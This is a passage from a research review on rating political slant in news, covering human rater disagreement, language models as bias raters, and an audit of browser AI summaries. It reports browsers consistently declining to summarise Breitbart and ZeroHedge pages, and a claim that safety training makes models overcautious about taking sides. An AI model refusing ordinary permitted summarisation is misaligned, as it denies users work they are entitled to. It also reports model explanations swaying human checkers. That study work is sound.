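The models reacted more strongly than people in every case except Llama on gender bias. That exception isn't very informative, because Llama gave almost every article the lowest rating whatever the definition. Wessel and colleagues suggest that people still rely partly on a general idea of bias when given a definition, while models stick closely to the prompt's wording. This fits the data, but the experiment did not test it directly.

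A model that takes a concept literally is useful to a researcher who has a precise concept in mind, but it can mislead one who asks about "political bias" and expects the answer to reflect what ordinary readers mean by the phrase. On political bias, changing the concept shifted GPT-4o's average rating four times as much as it shifted people's.

GPT-4o and Claude agreed well in their ratings of the same articles, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.82. Correlations between models and people were only 0.26 to 0.51. Some of that gap is probably due to noise in the human ratings, since even an ideal rater could not closely match a single person's rating. But all four models also rated the articles as less biased than people did, with averages of 2.09 to 2.45 against 3.11, and random noise would not produce such a consistent difference.

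### The same broadcast, biased both ways

Raters also disagree because their own politics differ. The classic demonstration is *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), in which Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed 144 Stanford students 36 minutes of American network news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Lebanon. Of these students, 68 described themselves as generally pro-Israeli, 27 as generally pro-Arab and 49 as mixed or neutral.

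Everyone watched the same six segments and rated them on a scale from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in favour of Israel), with 5 for fair and impartial. The pro-Israeli students gave an average rating of 2.9 and the pro-Arab students 6.7. Each group thought the coverage favoured the other side, a pattern psychologists call the hostile media effect.

Vallone and colleagues proposed two explanations and found support for both. The groups may have had different standards of fairness. Someone convinced that the facts overwhelmingly support one side will see an even-handed report as a distortion. The groups also seem to have perceived or remembered the broadcasts differently. Pro-Arab students reported that 42 per cent of the references to Israel were favourable and 26 per cent unfavourable, while pro-Israeli students put the figures at 16 and 57 per cent. A large gap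 in the bias ratings remained after the researchers allowed for these differences, so different perceptions cannot fully explain it.

In both partisan groups, the students who considered themselves better informed saw more bias against their own side. They were also more emotionally involved, so it is hard to say how much their knowledge contributed. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that hiring raters who follow politics closely would solve the problem.

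Averaging can also hide this disagreement. The midpoint between 2.9 and 6.7 is 4.8, close to "fair and impartial", so a panel with equal numbers from each camp would have given the broadcasts a centre rating that neither camp agreed with. That rating may be a sensible compromise, but it means something quite different from a centre rating that everyone agrees on.

### Ten thousand articles and little sign of party

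*Fair and Balanced?* (Budak, Goel and Rao, 2016) found that raters from different parties did not consistently place the same articles differently, which suggests that the hostile media effect is not as strong in ordinary news rating. In the study, 749 online workers rated 10,502 political articles that 13 major news outlets and two political blogs published in 2013. The workers had to live in the United States and pass a test of political knowledge.

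The researchers asked workers whether an article was positive, neutral or negative towards members of the Democratic Party, and asked the same about the Republican Party, each on a five-point scale. They did not ask whether the article was biased. They combined the two answers into a score from −1 (left) to 1 (right). The scores were uncorrelated with the workers' own party.

Two workers rated each article, and only one of them saw the outlet's name. Their ratings were similar, which suggests that the outlet's reputation had little influence. The two agreed at a rate of 81 per cent, which Budak and colleagues regard as a lower bound because seeing the name could have caused some of the differences.

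As with the 100 headlines, the 81 per cent agreement should be compared with chance. Raters labelled about 70 per cent of the news reports in The New York Times neutral, 20 per cent left and 10 per cent right. Two raters assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree 54 per cent of the time. If the 81 per cent counts matching left, neutral and right labels, it corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.59 for this mix, which suggests more modest agreement than the raw percentage. However, a preliminary check found that agreement remained at the level of earlier research when the neutral articles were excluded.

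The differences between mainstream outlets were small. The New York Times averaged −0.05 and Fox News 0.11, a gap of 0.16 on a scale where raters answer in steps of 0.5. Averages over hundreds of articles can be this precise even when individual ratings are unreliable, because random errors largely cancel out. Averaging over articles can't help someone who wants to know whether a browser changed the slant of one particular article.

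Budak and colleagues point out that an article can argue for a liberal or conservative position without favouring either party. Their score, which is based on a question about parties, would miss that slant.

### Why the two results differ

Wessel and colleagues also found almost no effect of politics. After allowing for the definitions, they estimated that political orientation shifted the ratings by no more than a tenth of a point on the six-point scale. Several explanations could reconcile this with the Stanford experiment, and some can be tested at least roughly.

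Wessel and colleagues asked how much bias an article contained, not which side it favoured. In the Stanford study, the pro-Israeli students' average rating was 2.1 points from the fair midpoint and the pro-Arab students' average was 1.7 points from it in the opposite direction, a gap of 3.8 points. If the students had rated only the amount of bias, the gap would have been 0.4 points, and the two groups would have appeared to agree even though they thought the same broadcast favoured opposite sides.

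Wessel and colleagues tested whether a participant's politics shifted the ratings overall, but not whether the match between the participant's politics and the article's did. They could therefore have missed an effect that cancels out across articles. For example, if liberals rated left-leaning articles 2 and right-leaning ones 4, and conservatives did the reverse, both groups would average 3 even though politics affected every rating.

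Hinterreiter and colleagues (2026) did look at that match in *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias*, asking 214 Americans to rate short news statements and to click on the biased words in some of the statements. On one of two accuracy measures, both liberals and conservatives were worse at spotting biased words in statements that fitted their own politics. The other measure showed this clearly only for liberals. But the match had no general effect on how biased people said a statement was, and liberals reported slightly more bias in statements from their own side. So cancelling may explain part of the result, but ratings of the amount of bias seem fairly unaffected by raters' politics even when a study looks for the match.

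Neither explanation works for Budak and colleagues, because their scale recorded the direction of bias. If Democrats had seen most articles as hostile to Democrats, and Republicans had seen them as hostile to Republicans, the scores would have correlated with the raters' party. The wording of the question probably helped. Raters can answer "Is this article negative towards Republicans?" without deciding how negative it should have been, so different standards of fairness matter less.

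*The Media Bias Detector* (Haider, Tohidi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument for rating an article's political lean instead of its bias. Two readers who disagree about what a fair article would look like may still agree on which party an article helps. But this argument does not address the other half of the hostile media effect, because readers who notice or remember different content could still disagree about lean.

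How involved readers are in the issue may matter most. Vallone and colleagues recruited some of their students from pro-Arab and pro-Israeli associations, within weeks of a massacre. They had earlier tried several times to produce the effect with articles about the 1980 presidential election, and failed. Few of those participants felt strongly about either candidate, and the election was already over. Paid workers who read a mixed batch of news articles are probably more like the election participants than the committed students.

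Raters' politics can still affect finer judgements. In *MBIC* (2021), a dataset of single sentences, raters with similar politics agreed with each other more often, especially liberals. *In Plain Sight* (2019) reports that annotators sometimes marked a policy they disliked as negative bias. For example, a liberal might do this with a sentence that only reports a politician's support for an anti-abortion law. Among the Dutch readers in *DpgMedia2019* (2019), those who placed themselves on the extreme right called fewer articles partisan than other groups did, but labelled more of them "right".

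### Articles, sentences and headlines

Raters can agree fairly well on whole articles. Haider and colleagues had three doctoral students in communication rate 50 articles on an 11-point scale from Democratic to Republican, and the average correlation between two raters was 0.76. The researchers had chosen articles from across the whole scale, which keeps them from clustering near the centre and makes a high correlation easier to reach. Correlation also does not measure constant differences between raters. If one rater places every article two points further right than another does, their ratings will still correlate perfectly.

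Shorter passages give more mixed results. In *Political Ideology and Polarization of Policy Positions* (2021), trained annotators judged the ideology of individual paragraphs separately for economic, social and foreign policy. Before any discussion, alpha was 0.44 for economic policy, 0.39 for social policy and 0.68 for foreign policy. In *MBIC*, raters only had to say whether each sentence was biased, and Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) was 0.21. Haider and colleagues decided not to rate single sentences for lean because the ratings did not seem reliable.

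These studies differ in too many ways to prove that length is the cause, but there is good reason to expect that it is. An article offers many cues, such as its verbs, its choice of quotations and the order of its facts, so a rater who misreads one can still be corrected by the others. If 70 per cent of people read any given cue as left-leaning and the rest read it as right-leaning, two raters who see a single cue will agree 58 per cent of the time. If they see nine independent cues and each goes with how they read most of the cues, they will agree 82 per cent of the time. Real cues are not independent, so the true gain would be smaller.

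A headline may contain only one cue to its political lean. How a rater scores "Government cuts welfare spending by 4%" depends on whether they think the percentage plays down the harm. The full article might make the lean clear by quoting only ministers or only claimants.

There are few good figures for how far people agree on left, centre and right ratings of headlines alone, and the closest ones measure agreement on other questions. *Computational Assessment of Hyperpartisanship in News Titles* (2023) reports a kappa of 0.69 among three annotators of 2,200 titles for whether a title was political. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (Banik, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.65 to 0.68 among three researchers who rated headlines and Facebook posts about Israel and Palestine. The researchers had detailed guidelines, met weekly to settle difficult cases, and used seven categories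 such as "biased against Israel", which name a target instead of a place on a left-right scale.

*The MediaSpin Dataset* (2024) comes closest to rewriting, because it covers headlines that news outlets edited after publication. Two of the researchers checked 509 labels for types of bias that an edit had added or removed. Agreement was 84.9 per cent, with a kappa of 0.67. Kappa was somewhat higher for added bias (0.72) than for removed bias (0.61). If that difference holds more widely, raters will agree less on whether a model has removed bias from a headline than on whether it has added bias.

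Comparing texts may be easier than rating them one at a time. In *Crossing the Aisle* (2023), annotators read several articles about the same story together. They agreed on the articles' relative ideology 90 per cent of the time and on each article's individual position 84 per cent of the time. The comparison probably allowed fewer answers, which would raise chance agreement, so the real advantage may be smaller than six points. The result is still encouraging for studies of rewriting, which always have two versions to compare.

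### When disagreement is worth keeping

Some disagreement is error. People get tired, skip paragraphs and click the wrong button. In the experiment by Wessel and colleagues, average reading time fell from 176 seconds for the first article to 104 for the sixth, although the ratings showed no drift. Researchers can measure carelessness directly by showing people the same text twice and checking whether they give the same answer. Wessel and colleagues did not do this, so they cannot say how much of the disagreement came from people who would have answered differently the second time.

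Disagreement is informative when it follows a pattern. The linguist and the computer scientist disagreed mostly in one direction: the linguist called 284 sentences biased that the computer scientist called factual. The judges who reviewed these cases usually sided with the linguist, which suggests that the computer scientist was overlooking bias. The Stanford students split along political lines, a disagreement no judge could have settled by pointing to a detail one side had missed.

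Wessel and colleagues found that confident participants gave more extreme ratings, but their confidence did not indicate that they agreed with each other.

Researchers often remove disagreement through discussion, majority vote or dropping the difficult texts. Dropping them makes the task look easier than it is. Budak and colleagues trained a program to identify political news and tested it on 1,005 articles. It was right for 87 per cent of the articles on which two workers had agreed, but for only 78 per cent of the full set, with one worker's answer chosen at random as correct. Part of that fall is unavoidable, since no program can match two conflicting answers, but a real news feed contains the difficult articles too.

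A majority vote can also hide the effect of rewriting. Suppose ten people rate a headline, four as left and six as centre. After a model rewrites it, all ten rate it as centre. The majority label is centre both times, so a study that kept only that label would record no change, even though four readers no longer see a left slant.

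## Can a language model do the rating?

Having people rate every article and every rewrite is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a language model instead. How well this seems to work depends heavily on the test. A model from 2024 agreed with trained readers of television transcripts about as closely as the readers agreed with one another. When other researchers compared nine mostly newer models with AllSides labels, the best model matched the labels less than half the time.

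### How to build a model rater

A model rater is an ordinary language model given a fixed set of instructions, called a prompt, that describes the task, gives the scale and ends with the text to be rated. Chatterjee's very short prompt told the model that it was a classifier of US political bias and must return only "left", "center" or "right". Wang and colleagues added a sentence defining each label. Some researchers also include a few labelled examples, which makes the prompt "few-shot". A prompt without examples is "zero-shot".

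Most prompts force the model to choose a label even when the text contains little evidence for one. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, told their models to use the midpoint if the evidence was "absent, balanced, mixed, ambiguous, or unclear". This rule is sensible, but a centre rating can then mean that the text was balanced, that it had no political content or that the model could not classify it.

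The order in which a language model gives its score and explanation also matters, because each word it writes can depend on the words before it. Haider and colleagues have GPT-4o (2024) write a short analysis of an article before scoring it from −5 (Democratic) to +5 (Republican), so the analysis can influence the score. Dutta and colleagues ask the same model for a score from 0 to 100 first and an explanation afterwards, so the explanation may be useful to a human reader but cannot affect the score.

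Researchers can also control how randomly the model chooses words with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of zero, the model nearly always picks the most likely next word, so it gives nearly the same answer each time.

A language model used as a rater needs to meet three requirements, and it can do well on one and badly on another. Its ratings need to match those of people who have read the same texts. They also need to stay the same when the prompt is repeated or changed in ways that have nothing to do with politics. Finally, they should reflect slant rather than things that often accompany it, such as the topic, the newspaper's style or a gloomy tone.

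### Nine models and 12,000 articles

In January 2026, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues ran a large test of agreement, reported in *Left, Right, or Center?* (2026). They gave nine models the headline and full text of 12,000 articles from Baly and colleagues' AllSides dataset, split equally between left, centre and right labels. Each model received the same few-shot prompt and had to return one label per article.

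| Model | Year of release | Correct labels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | 48.0% | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 47.5% | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 47.0% | 0.21 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 42.9% | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 40.8% | 0.11 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 2025 | 39.6% | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2025 | 37.3% | 0.06 |
| Phi 4 mini | 2025 | 35.4% | 0.03 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 2025 | 33.5% | 0.00 |

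Each label covers a third of the articles, so a model that ignored the text would be right about 33 per cent of the time, whatever mix of labels it gave. Claude was right 48 per cent of the time, which is 15 points above chance out of a possible 67 and gives a kappa of 0.22. Ministral did about as well as guessing.

Claude, GPT-5, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek all labelled far too many articles centre, a tendency that Kennedy and colleagues call centre-collapse. Ministral, Phi and Qwen did so to a lesser extent. Claude and GPT-5 used the left and right labels more often than the other commercial models, which helps explain why they performed best. Llama was the exception and tended to label articles further right than AllSides did. Kennedy and colleagues describe this as a left-wing bias, presumably because ordinary articles look right-wing to a left-wing rater.

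Accuracy alone can hide centre-collapse, so researchers often also report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. The F1 score for left, for example, combines the share of texts the model labelled left that have a left reference label with the share of texts with a left reference label that the model labelled left. A model that labelled every article centre would get 33 per cent of these articles right, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.17 because its F1 scores for left and right would both be zero. Claude's macro-F1 was 0.46 and DeepSeek's was 0.29.

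Centre-collapse is especially awkward in studies of rewritten news because it makes the rewriting look more faithful than it was. Suppose a rater recognises only half of the left-leaning articles as left and calls the rest centre. If a browser's rewriting then removes the slant from all of them, the rater will detect a change in only half, because it had already rated the others as centre. It will also miss some of the slant that a rewriting model adds.

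Kennedy and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models overcautious about taking sides, and their conclusion states this fairly firmly. But they did not test it, for instance by comparing versions of one model with and without safety training. The forced choice could also produce some of this pattern if models choose centre when unsure.

### Are the models wrong, or the labels?

There are good reasons to doubt the labels. Nearly all of them match the outlet's label, so a careful rater who marks a left-leaning paper's plain report as centre will probably be marked wrong. Kennedy and colleagues also found that most of the commercial models largely agreed with one another, as we would expect if the models were reading the articles in a similar way and the labels measured something else, though the models could also share the same mistake. The researchers could not check whether their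 prompt matched the instructions behind the AllSides labels, and they treat the labels as a practical reference and not as the truth.

Wang and colleagues have more direct evidence. GPT-4o matched 62 per cent of the labels in the same dataset when the prompt briefly defined the three labels, and 68 per cent when it also listed which news organisations are usually left, centre or right. The articles were the same, so the model apparently got some labels right by working out who had published them. A longer prompt with many indicators of left and right bias did worse than the short one, at 59 per cent.

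But the labels can't be the only reason for the model's low scores, because people can match labels of this kind quite well. Wang and colleagues had two trained researchers classify 60 short news excerpts from 2024, using each outlet's AllSides rating as the reference label. One researcher matched 90 per cent of the labels and the other 82 per cent. GPT-4o matched between 41 and 45 per cent on the full collection of 17,166 excerpts from which the 60 came. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, since the research team picked the 60 by hand and the two researchers may have known that a third of them belonged in each category, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of around 40 points.

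The same study suggests that people also favour the centre. Both trained researchers chose centre more often than AllSides did. So did 124 members of the public, whose results imply that they called about half of the same excerpts centre, when only a third had that label from AllSides. The members of the public matched the AllSides labels 47 per cent of the time, about as often as the models did in Kennedy and colleagues' test. The trained researchers' disagreements were mostly about whether an excerpt had enough slant to count, and very rarely about which side it favoured. Centre-collapse may therefore occur partly because raters require more slant than AllSides does before they call an excerpt left or right.

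Training helps, as it should if the bar is the problem. Chatterjee fine-tuned GPT-4o mini (2024) by training it further on articles with their AllSides labels, and its macro-F1 rose from 50 to 72 on a scale of 0 to 100. Llama 3.3 70B (2024), a larger model without this extra training, scored 55.

It is less clear what the model learned. It may have learned how much slant AllSides requires before calling an article left or right. It may also have learned to recognise newspapers, as BERT did, in which case the improvement would not carry over to a browser's summary. Chatterjee's analysis does not control for the outlet.

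These scores also depend a good deal on the set-up. GPT-4o matched 62 per cent of the labels in Wang and colleagues' study, while GPT-5, released a year later, matched 47.5 per cent in Kennedy and colleagues' study, which used a balanced sample of the same dataset. Even GPT-4o mini, a small model, had a higher macro-F1 without tuning in Chatterjee's study than Claude Sonnet 4.5 had in Kennedy and colleagues'. The studies used different prompts and samples, and those differences apparently outweighed any improvement in the models, which are unlikely to have become worse at rating news during 2025. The table is therefore a poor guide to which 2025 model is the best rater, and it can't be used to compare the models of late 2026.

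### One sentence, sixteen scales

Jo and colleagues tested stability in October 2026 with newer models. They wanted to know whether a model gives the same text the same rating when only the scale changes. They built 16 scales by combining three features:

- whether the model could use decimals or only whole numbers
- whether the scale had a range of 3, 5, 11 or 21 points
- whether it had negative numbers, as in −5 to +5, or not, as in 0 to 10

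For politics, the researchers used the 1,700 sentences from American news articles in the *MBIC* dataset. Five models released in 2026 (GPT 5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8 27B and GLM 5.3 Flash) rated every sentence on every scale. The researchers then compared pairs of scales that differed in just one feature.

To compare a 4 out of 5 with a 7 out of 10, they first converted every score to a position between 0 and 1:

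z = (score − lowest possible score) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

Numerical sensitivity is how far the average text moves between two scales, s and t:

numerical sensitivity = average of |z on scale s − z on scale t|

Semantic sensitivity is about what the score means. Jo and colleagues cut the range from 0 to 1 into equal thirds for left, centre and right, and counted the texts that changed category:

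semantic sensitivity = texts that change category / all texts

A made-up example shows why both measures are needed. A model rates one sentence 2 on a scale from 1 to 5 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. These ratings convert to 0.25 and 0.40, so the rating moves by 0.15, from left to centre. The model rates a second sentence 4 and 10 on the same scales, which convert to 0.75 and 1. This rating moves further, by 0.25, but stays on the right. Across the two sentences, numerical sensitivity is 0.20 and semantic sensitivity is 50 per cent.

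In the real data, changing one feature of the scale moved 13 to 15 per cent of the political sentences into another category, depending on the feature. The figure was 8 to 10 per cent for film reviews rated as positive or negative, and 29 to 40 per cent for online comments rated for toxicity. Across all three tasks, scores moved by about a tenth of the scale.

Some of this movement comes from converting the ratings to a common scale. On the whole-number scale from −5 to +5, the mildest left rating is −1, which converts to 0.40 and counts as centre. On the scale from 1 to 5, the mildest left rating is 2, which converts to 0.25 and counts as left. A model could therefore rate a sentence slightly left on both scales and still appear to change its answer. The movement still matters, because a researcher who collapses a long scale into three categories faces the same problem.

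Chance probably contributes as well, because the three open models ran with a fair amount of randomness. Jo and colleagues don't report how often a model changed category when it rated the same sentence twice on the same scale, so we can't tell how much of the 13 to 15 per cent is due to the scale.

More detailed instructions barely changed the model's sensitivity to the scale. A rubric asked it to score each text on five dimensions, such as economic policy and support for a party, before giving an overall score. The result suggests that models have trouble turning a judgement into a number consistently, and that vague criteria are not the cause of the instability. More reasoning also made little difference. At the highest reasoning setting, the open models changed category slightly less often when the format or sign of the scale changed, and just as often when the range changed.

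The rubric also lowered agreement with the reference labels for every model on every scale, with the average macro-F1 falling from 0.56 to 0.51. The reference labels describe the outlet that published each sentence, so a rubric that focuses a model more on the sentence itself could lower this score without making the ratings worse. The models' heavy use of the middle category could have the same effect. They put 44 to 67 per cent of the sentences there, depending on the scale, compared with 19 per cent for the outlet labels. Most single sentences from a partisan paper are probably not partisan, and the models had been instructed to use the midpoint for such sentences.

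The choice of rating scale affected accuracy about as much as one might expect the choice of model to. With the same model and prompt, macro-F1 was 0.09 to 0.23 higher on the best scale than on the worst. It averaged 0.58 on 3-point whole-number scales and 0.48 on 21-point ones.

Differences in rating scales make studies hard to compare. Xia and colleagues rate slant from −2 to 2, Haider and colleagues from −5 to 5, and Dutta and colleagues from 0 to 100. If one study finds that rewriting moved 10 per cent of articles toward the centre and another finds 20 per cent, the scales alone could account for the difference. This is less of a problem within a single study, where the original and the rewrite are rated on the same scale. Jo and colleagues recommend repeating the main analysis on at least one other scale, which takes little extra work when the rater is a model.

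### Does the model react to slant or to tone?

A rater can be accurate and stable for the wrong reasons. Chatterjee examined one possible reason, the article's tone towards politicians and political topics. Experts' and models' labels both vary with this tone, as described earlier, but by different amounts.

Llama 3.3 listed the people and ideas in each AllSides article and scored the tone towards each. Chatterjee combined these scores into a score for each topic, such as Donald Trump or healthcare, then used the same tone scores with left, centre and right labels from four sources: AllSides experts, Llama 3.3, GPT-4o mini, and GPT-4o mini after fine-tuning.

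Simply correlating tone with labels would be misleading, because some topics may attract both a certain tone and a certain kind of outlet. Chatterjee used double machine learning to deal with this. One statistical model predicts an article's label from its topics, and another predicts its tone from the same topics. Subtracting these predictions from the actual label and tone leaves the parts that the topics do not explain. If the leftover tone still predicts the leftover label, tone seems to have an effect of its own.

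With left, centre and right coded as 0, 1 and 2, a one-standard-deviation increase in warmth towards Trump moved the experts' labels 0.043 steps to the right on average. It moved Llama's labels 0.106 steps, about two and a half times as much. The fine-tuned GPT-4o mini was close to the experts, at 0.045 steps.

A second analysis compared articles that were relatively cold towards Trump with ones that were relatively warm. The difference in ratings was 0.135 steps for the experts, 0.158 for the fine-tuned model, 0.255 for GPT-4o mini without fine-tuning and 0.316 for Llama. Llama agreed with AllSides better than the untuned GPT-4o mini did, as measured by macro-F1, but its tone effect was larger and so further from the experts'.

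An overreaction to tone would distort studies of rewriting. Suppose a browser summary drops an article's hostile adjectives about Trump but still quotes only his opponents. The rater would move the text to the centre because the tone is milder, even though the choice of sources is as one-sided as before.

The true gap between models and people may be smaller than these figures suggest. If most AllSides labels repeat the outlet's rating, the tone of a single article could hardly change them, and the experts would seem less swayed by tone for a reason unrelated to good judgement. A model fine-tuned on those labels would learn to be equally insensitive to tone. Llama both scored the tone and assigned labels, so any quirk in how it reads an article could strengthen the link between the two. Llama's two roles do not explain why the figure for the untuned GPT-4o mini was still almost twice the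 experts' figure.

### Comparing the model with people who read the same text

Dutta and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores with human ratings rather than outlet labels. Three trained research assistants read and rated 250 segments of television news, each about 800 words long, chosen from across the whole range of GPT-4o's scores and from 12 topic categories. GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the average human rating. The model agreed with individual raters almost as closely as the raters agreed with each other, with an average weighted kappa of 0.87 compared with 0.88.

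GPT-4o agreed with people just as well on segments that aired after October 2023, when its training data ends, so it was not simply remembering broadcasts from that data. A transcript may still contain a presenter's name that gives away the station.

Four more models, all from 2025, rated the same segments: Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek V3.1. Their scores explained 75 to 84 per cent of the variation in the human ratings, compared with 83 per cent for GPT-4o. On a larger sample of episodes, they differed from GPT-4o in consistent ways. Grok gave more extreme scores, Gemini and DeepSeek gave scores closer to the centre, and Llama's scores were slightly further left. The study's main conclusions about the stations held with every model. The models ranked broadcasts from liberal to conservative in largely the same order, but the label given to a segment near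 the edge of the centre can depend on the model. If 40 is the boundary between liberal and neutral, Gemini could easily rate a segment neutral that GPT-4o scores at 38.

The Media Bias Detector, a website and dataset by Haider and colleagues, uses GPT-4o to rate articles from major American publishers every day. Three doctoral students also rated 50 of the articles. The correlation between the model's ratings and each student's averaged 0.80, slightly higher than the 0.76 between the students. With so few articles, the uncertainty is wide (0.68 to 0.89 for the model), so the result shows that the model is in the same range as a trained person but does not show that it is better.

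| | AllSides articles | Television segments | Media Bias Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 12,000 | 250 | 50 |
| Source of the reference | AllSides, mostly matching the outlet's label | Three research assistants | Three doctoral students |
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (best of nine) | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| Model's agreement with the reference | Kappa 0.22 | Weighted kappa 0.87 | Correlation 0.80 |
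| Agreement between people | Not measured | Weighted kappa 0.88 | Correlation 0.76 |

A likely explanation for the contrast is that the two smaller studies compared the model with people who had judged the text itself. The three statistics are not interchangeable, but the contrast is too large for that alone to explain it. Better models can't explain it either, since GPT-4o is older than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

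They also made the task easier by including many strongly partisan texts. Such texts can be rare in ordinary broadcasts. GPT-4o scored only 9 of the 86,131 segments it rated below 10. When Dutta and colleagues compared GPT-4o with human labels from an earlier study of television, the correlation was 0.80 and macro-F1 0.78. This agreement is still good, and probably closer to what a researcher should expect from everyday news.

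Haider and colleagues ran their prompt five times on 50 articles and got identical ratings for 35 of them, with an average correlation of 0.99 between runs. A rater can be this consistent and still give different answers on a different scale, so a repeat test can't replace the kind of test Jo and colleagues ran.

The Media Bias Detector's ratings work well for comparing publishers but less well for measuring what a rewrite changed. Its averages for each publisher correlate almost perfectly with those that Budak and colleagues obtained from human raters (R² = 0.976). However, GPT-4o tends to rate articles that support social justice movements as Democratic-leaning even if they mention neither party, because the cause is associated with Democrats. A rewrite keeps the topic, so a rating based partly on the topic may barely change when the wording changes.

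The system also rates headlines separately, and its ratings place them slightly more to the Republican side than their articles. This would matter to anyone studying rewritten headlines, but the published validation covers only full articles. Neither study tested GPT-4o on texts that a model had rewritten. The most relevant test would have both people and the model rate an original and its rewrite, and check whether their ratings show the same change.

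### What happens when checkers see the model's answer

All of these tests use human judgement as an independent check. That judgement is no longer independent if people see the model's answer before they decide, as Wang and colleagues found with the 124 members of the public.

Each participant read three short excerpts about the same event, from a left, a centre and a right outlet. They labelled each excerpt and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw GPT-4o's label with an explanation and could change their answer. Half the participants got a one-sentence explanation and the other half got three bullet points.

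People changed 14 of 186 answers (8 per cent) with the short explanation and 37 of 186 (20 per cent) with the detailed one, about three times the odds. When they had initially disagreed with the model, they came to agree with it in 10 of 68 cases with the short explanation and 32 of 76 with the detailed one.

The detailed explanations led people away from the reference label as much as towards it. When GPT-4o's label matched the reference, the share of participants' answers that also matched rose from 68 to 76 per cent. When it did not match, the share fell from 26 to 18 per cent. These changes cancelled out, leaving the overall share at 47 per cent. Average confidence still rose from 5.3 to 5.8, and the increase was the same whether or not the model's label matched the reference.

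Only 51 answers changed in the experiment, so the size of the effect is uncertain. GPT-4o produced the short and detailed versions separately and labelled 8 of the 60 excerpts differently in the two, although the result held when the researchers left those excerpts out. Every participant saw the model's answer, so some of the extra confidence may have come from reading the excerpt a second time.

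Even so, the results are worrying for anyone who uses people to check a model. After seeing the model's answers, participants agreed more often with the model (72 per cent, up from 61) and with one another (an average alpha of 0.28, up from 0.18). Researchers normally take the first as a sign that the rater is valid and the second as a sign that the task is reliable, but here both rose while agreement with the reference labels did not change. A team that showed its checkers the model's label and reasoning could therefore report excellent agreement while learning very little about how well the model rates.

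Having people rate the texts before they see the model's output keeps it from influencing their ratings. The doctoral students who tested the Media Bias Detector coded their 50 articles independently. The system's daily checks, in which trained annotators validate a random sample of its output, are more vulnerable to this influence. GPT-4o writes an analysis of each article, partly to help with human oversight, and an annotator who reads it first may find it convincing even when the score is wrong.

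## What happens to slant when models rewrite the news?

The summary tools built into web browsers usually preserve the slant of an American news article or reduce it slightly. This is the main political finding of Xia and colleagues, who carried out the first large-scale audit of these tools. Researchers who studied other kinds of rewriting, or measured slant differently, have reported results that seem to contradict it.

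### Three browsers and 13,777 articles

Xia and colleagues began with 1,000 political articles from each of 15 American outlets, dating from January 2024 to June 2025. Five of the outlets lean left, five are centrist and five lean right, according to Media Bias/Fact Check scores. In February and March 2026, the researchers used a script to open each article in Chrome, Edge and Comet, request a summary as an ordinary user would, and save the result. They dropped videos, very short pieces and articles that at least one browser had failed to summarise, which left 13,777 articles and 41,331 summaries.

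The audit left out Breitbart and ZeroHedge because the browsers consistently declined to summarise pages from either site, so it can't show how browsers treat the outlets they refuse.

GPT-5.2 rated every article and summary from −2 (very left) to 2 (very right), placing 2,919 articles left of centre, 2,477 right of centre and the other 8,381 at the centre. Averaged over the three browsers, 28.3 per cent of the left-leaning articles and 33.3 per cent of the right-leaning ones got a less slanted summary. About seven in ten slanted articles did not, which suits publishers who want faithful summaries better than readers who want neutral ones.

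The paper gives two figures for how often browsers add slant to an article that had none. The rate in its introduction is 2.6 per cent, but in its results section 94.7 per cent of centre articles got a centre summary, which leaves 5.3 per cent. The smaller figure appears to be the average of the rates at which centre articles moved left and moved right. The overall rate is the sum of the two, 5.3 per cent. The published label counts support this reading, because the browsers would have produced several hundred more centre summaries if only 2.6 per cent of centre articles had gained a slant.

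On average, a browser reduced the slant of about 1,650 articles and added slant to about 440, but the three browsers differed a good deal.

| | Original articles | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning articles with a less slanted summary | – | 34% | 30% | 21% |
| Right-leaning articles with a less slanted summary | – | 53% | 28% | 19% |
| Share of all texts rated centre | 61% | 75% | 68% | 63% |
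| Left-leaning texts for each right-leaning text | 1.18 | 1.69 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

Comet reduced the slant of about a fifth of the slanted articles, but the share of centre texts rose only from 61 to 63 per cent. Judging from the counts, this is because it also added slant to between 600 and 850 centre articles.

Edge removed the most slant, softening 53 per cent of right-leaning articles and 34 per cent of left-leaning ones. Chrome and Comet treated the two sides about equally. Edge left fewer slanted texts of both kinds, but the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning texts rose from 1.18 to 1 in the original articles to 1.69 to 1 in Edge's versions.

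Xia and colleagues also used GPT-5.2 to rate each text as positive, neutral or negative towards each party. The next table shows the share of articles whose stance became more neutral in the summary.

| Stance of the article | Articles | Edge | Chrome | Comet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours Democrats | 752 | 37% | 38% | 30% | 35% |
| Criticises Democrats | 2,136 | 37% | 33% | 30% | 33% |
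| Favours Republicans | 835 | 53% | 40% | 31% | 41% |
| Criticises Republicans | 4,203 | 24% | 24% | 20% | 23% |

All three browsers toned down praise of Republicans much more often than criticism of them. For Democrats there was hardly any difference.

### Is the asymmetry in the browsers or in the articles?

To find out why, the researchers read 20 of the articles and their 60 summaries. They noticed that an article usually favours a party through upbeat framing, selective emphasis or one-sided quotation, which a summary can easily lose. Criticism is more often the substance of the article, so a summary that dropped it would no longer describe the same story.

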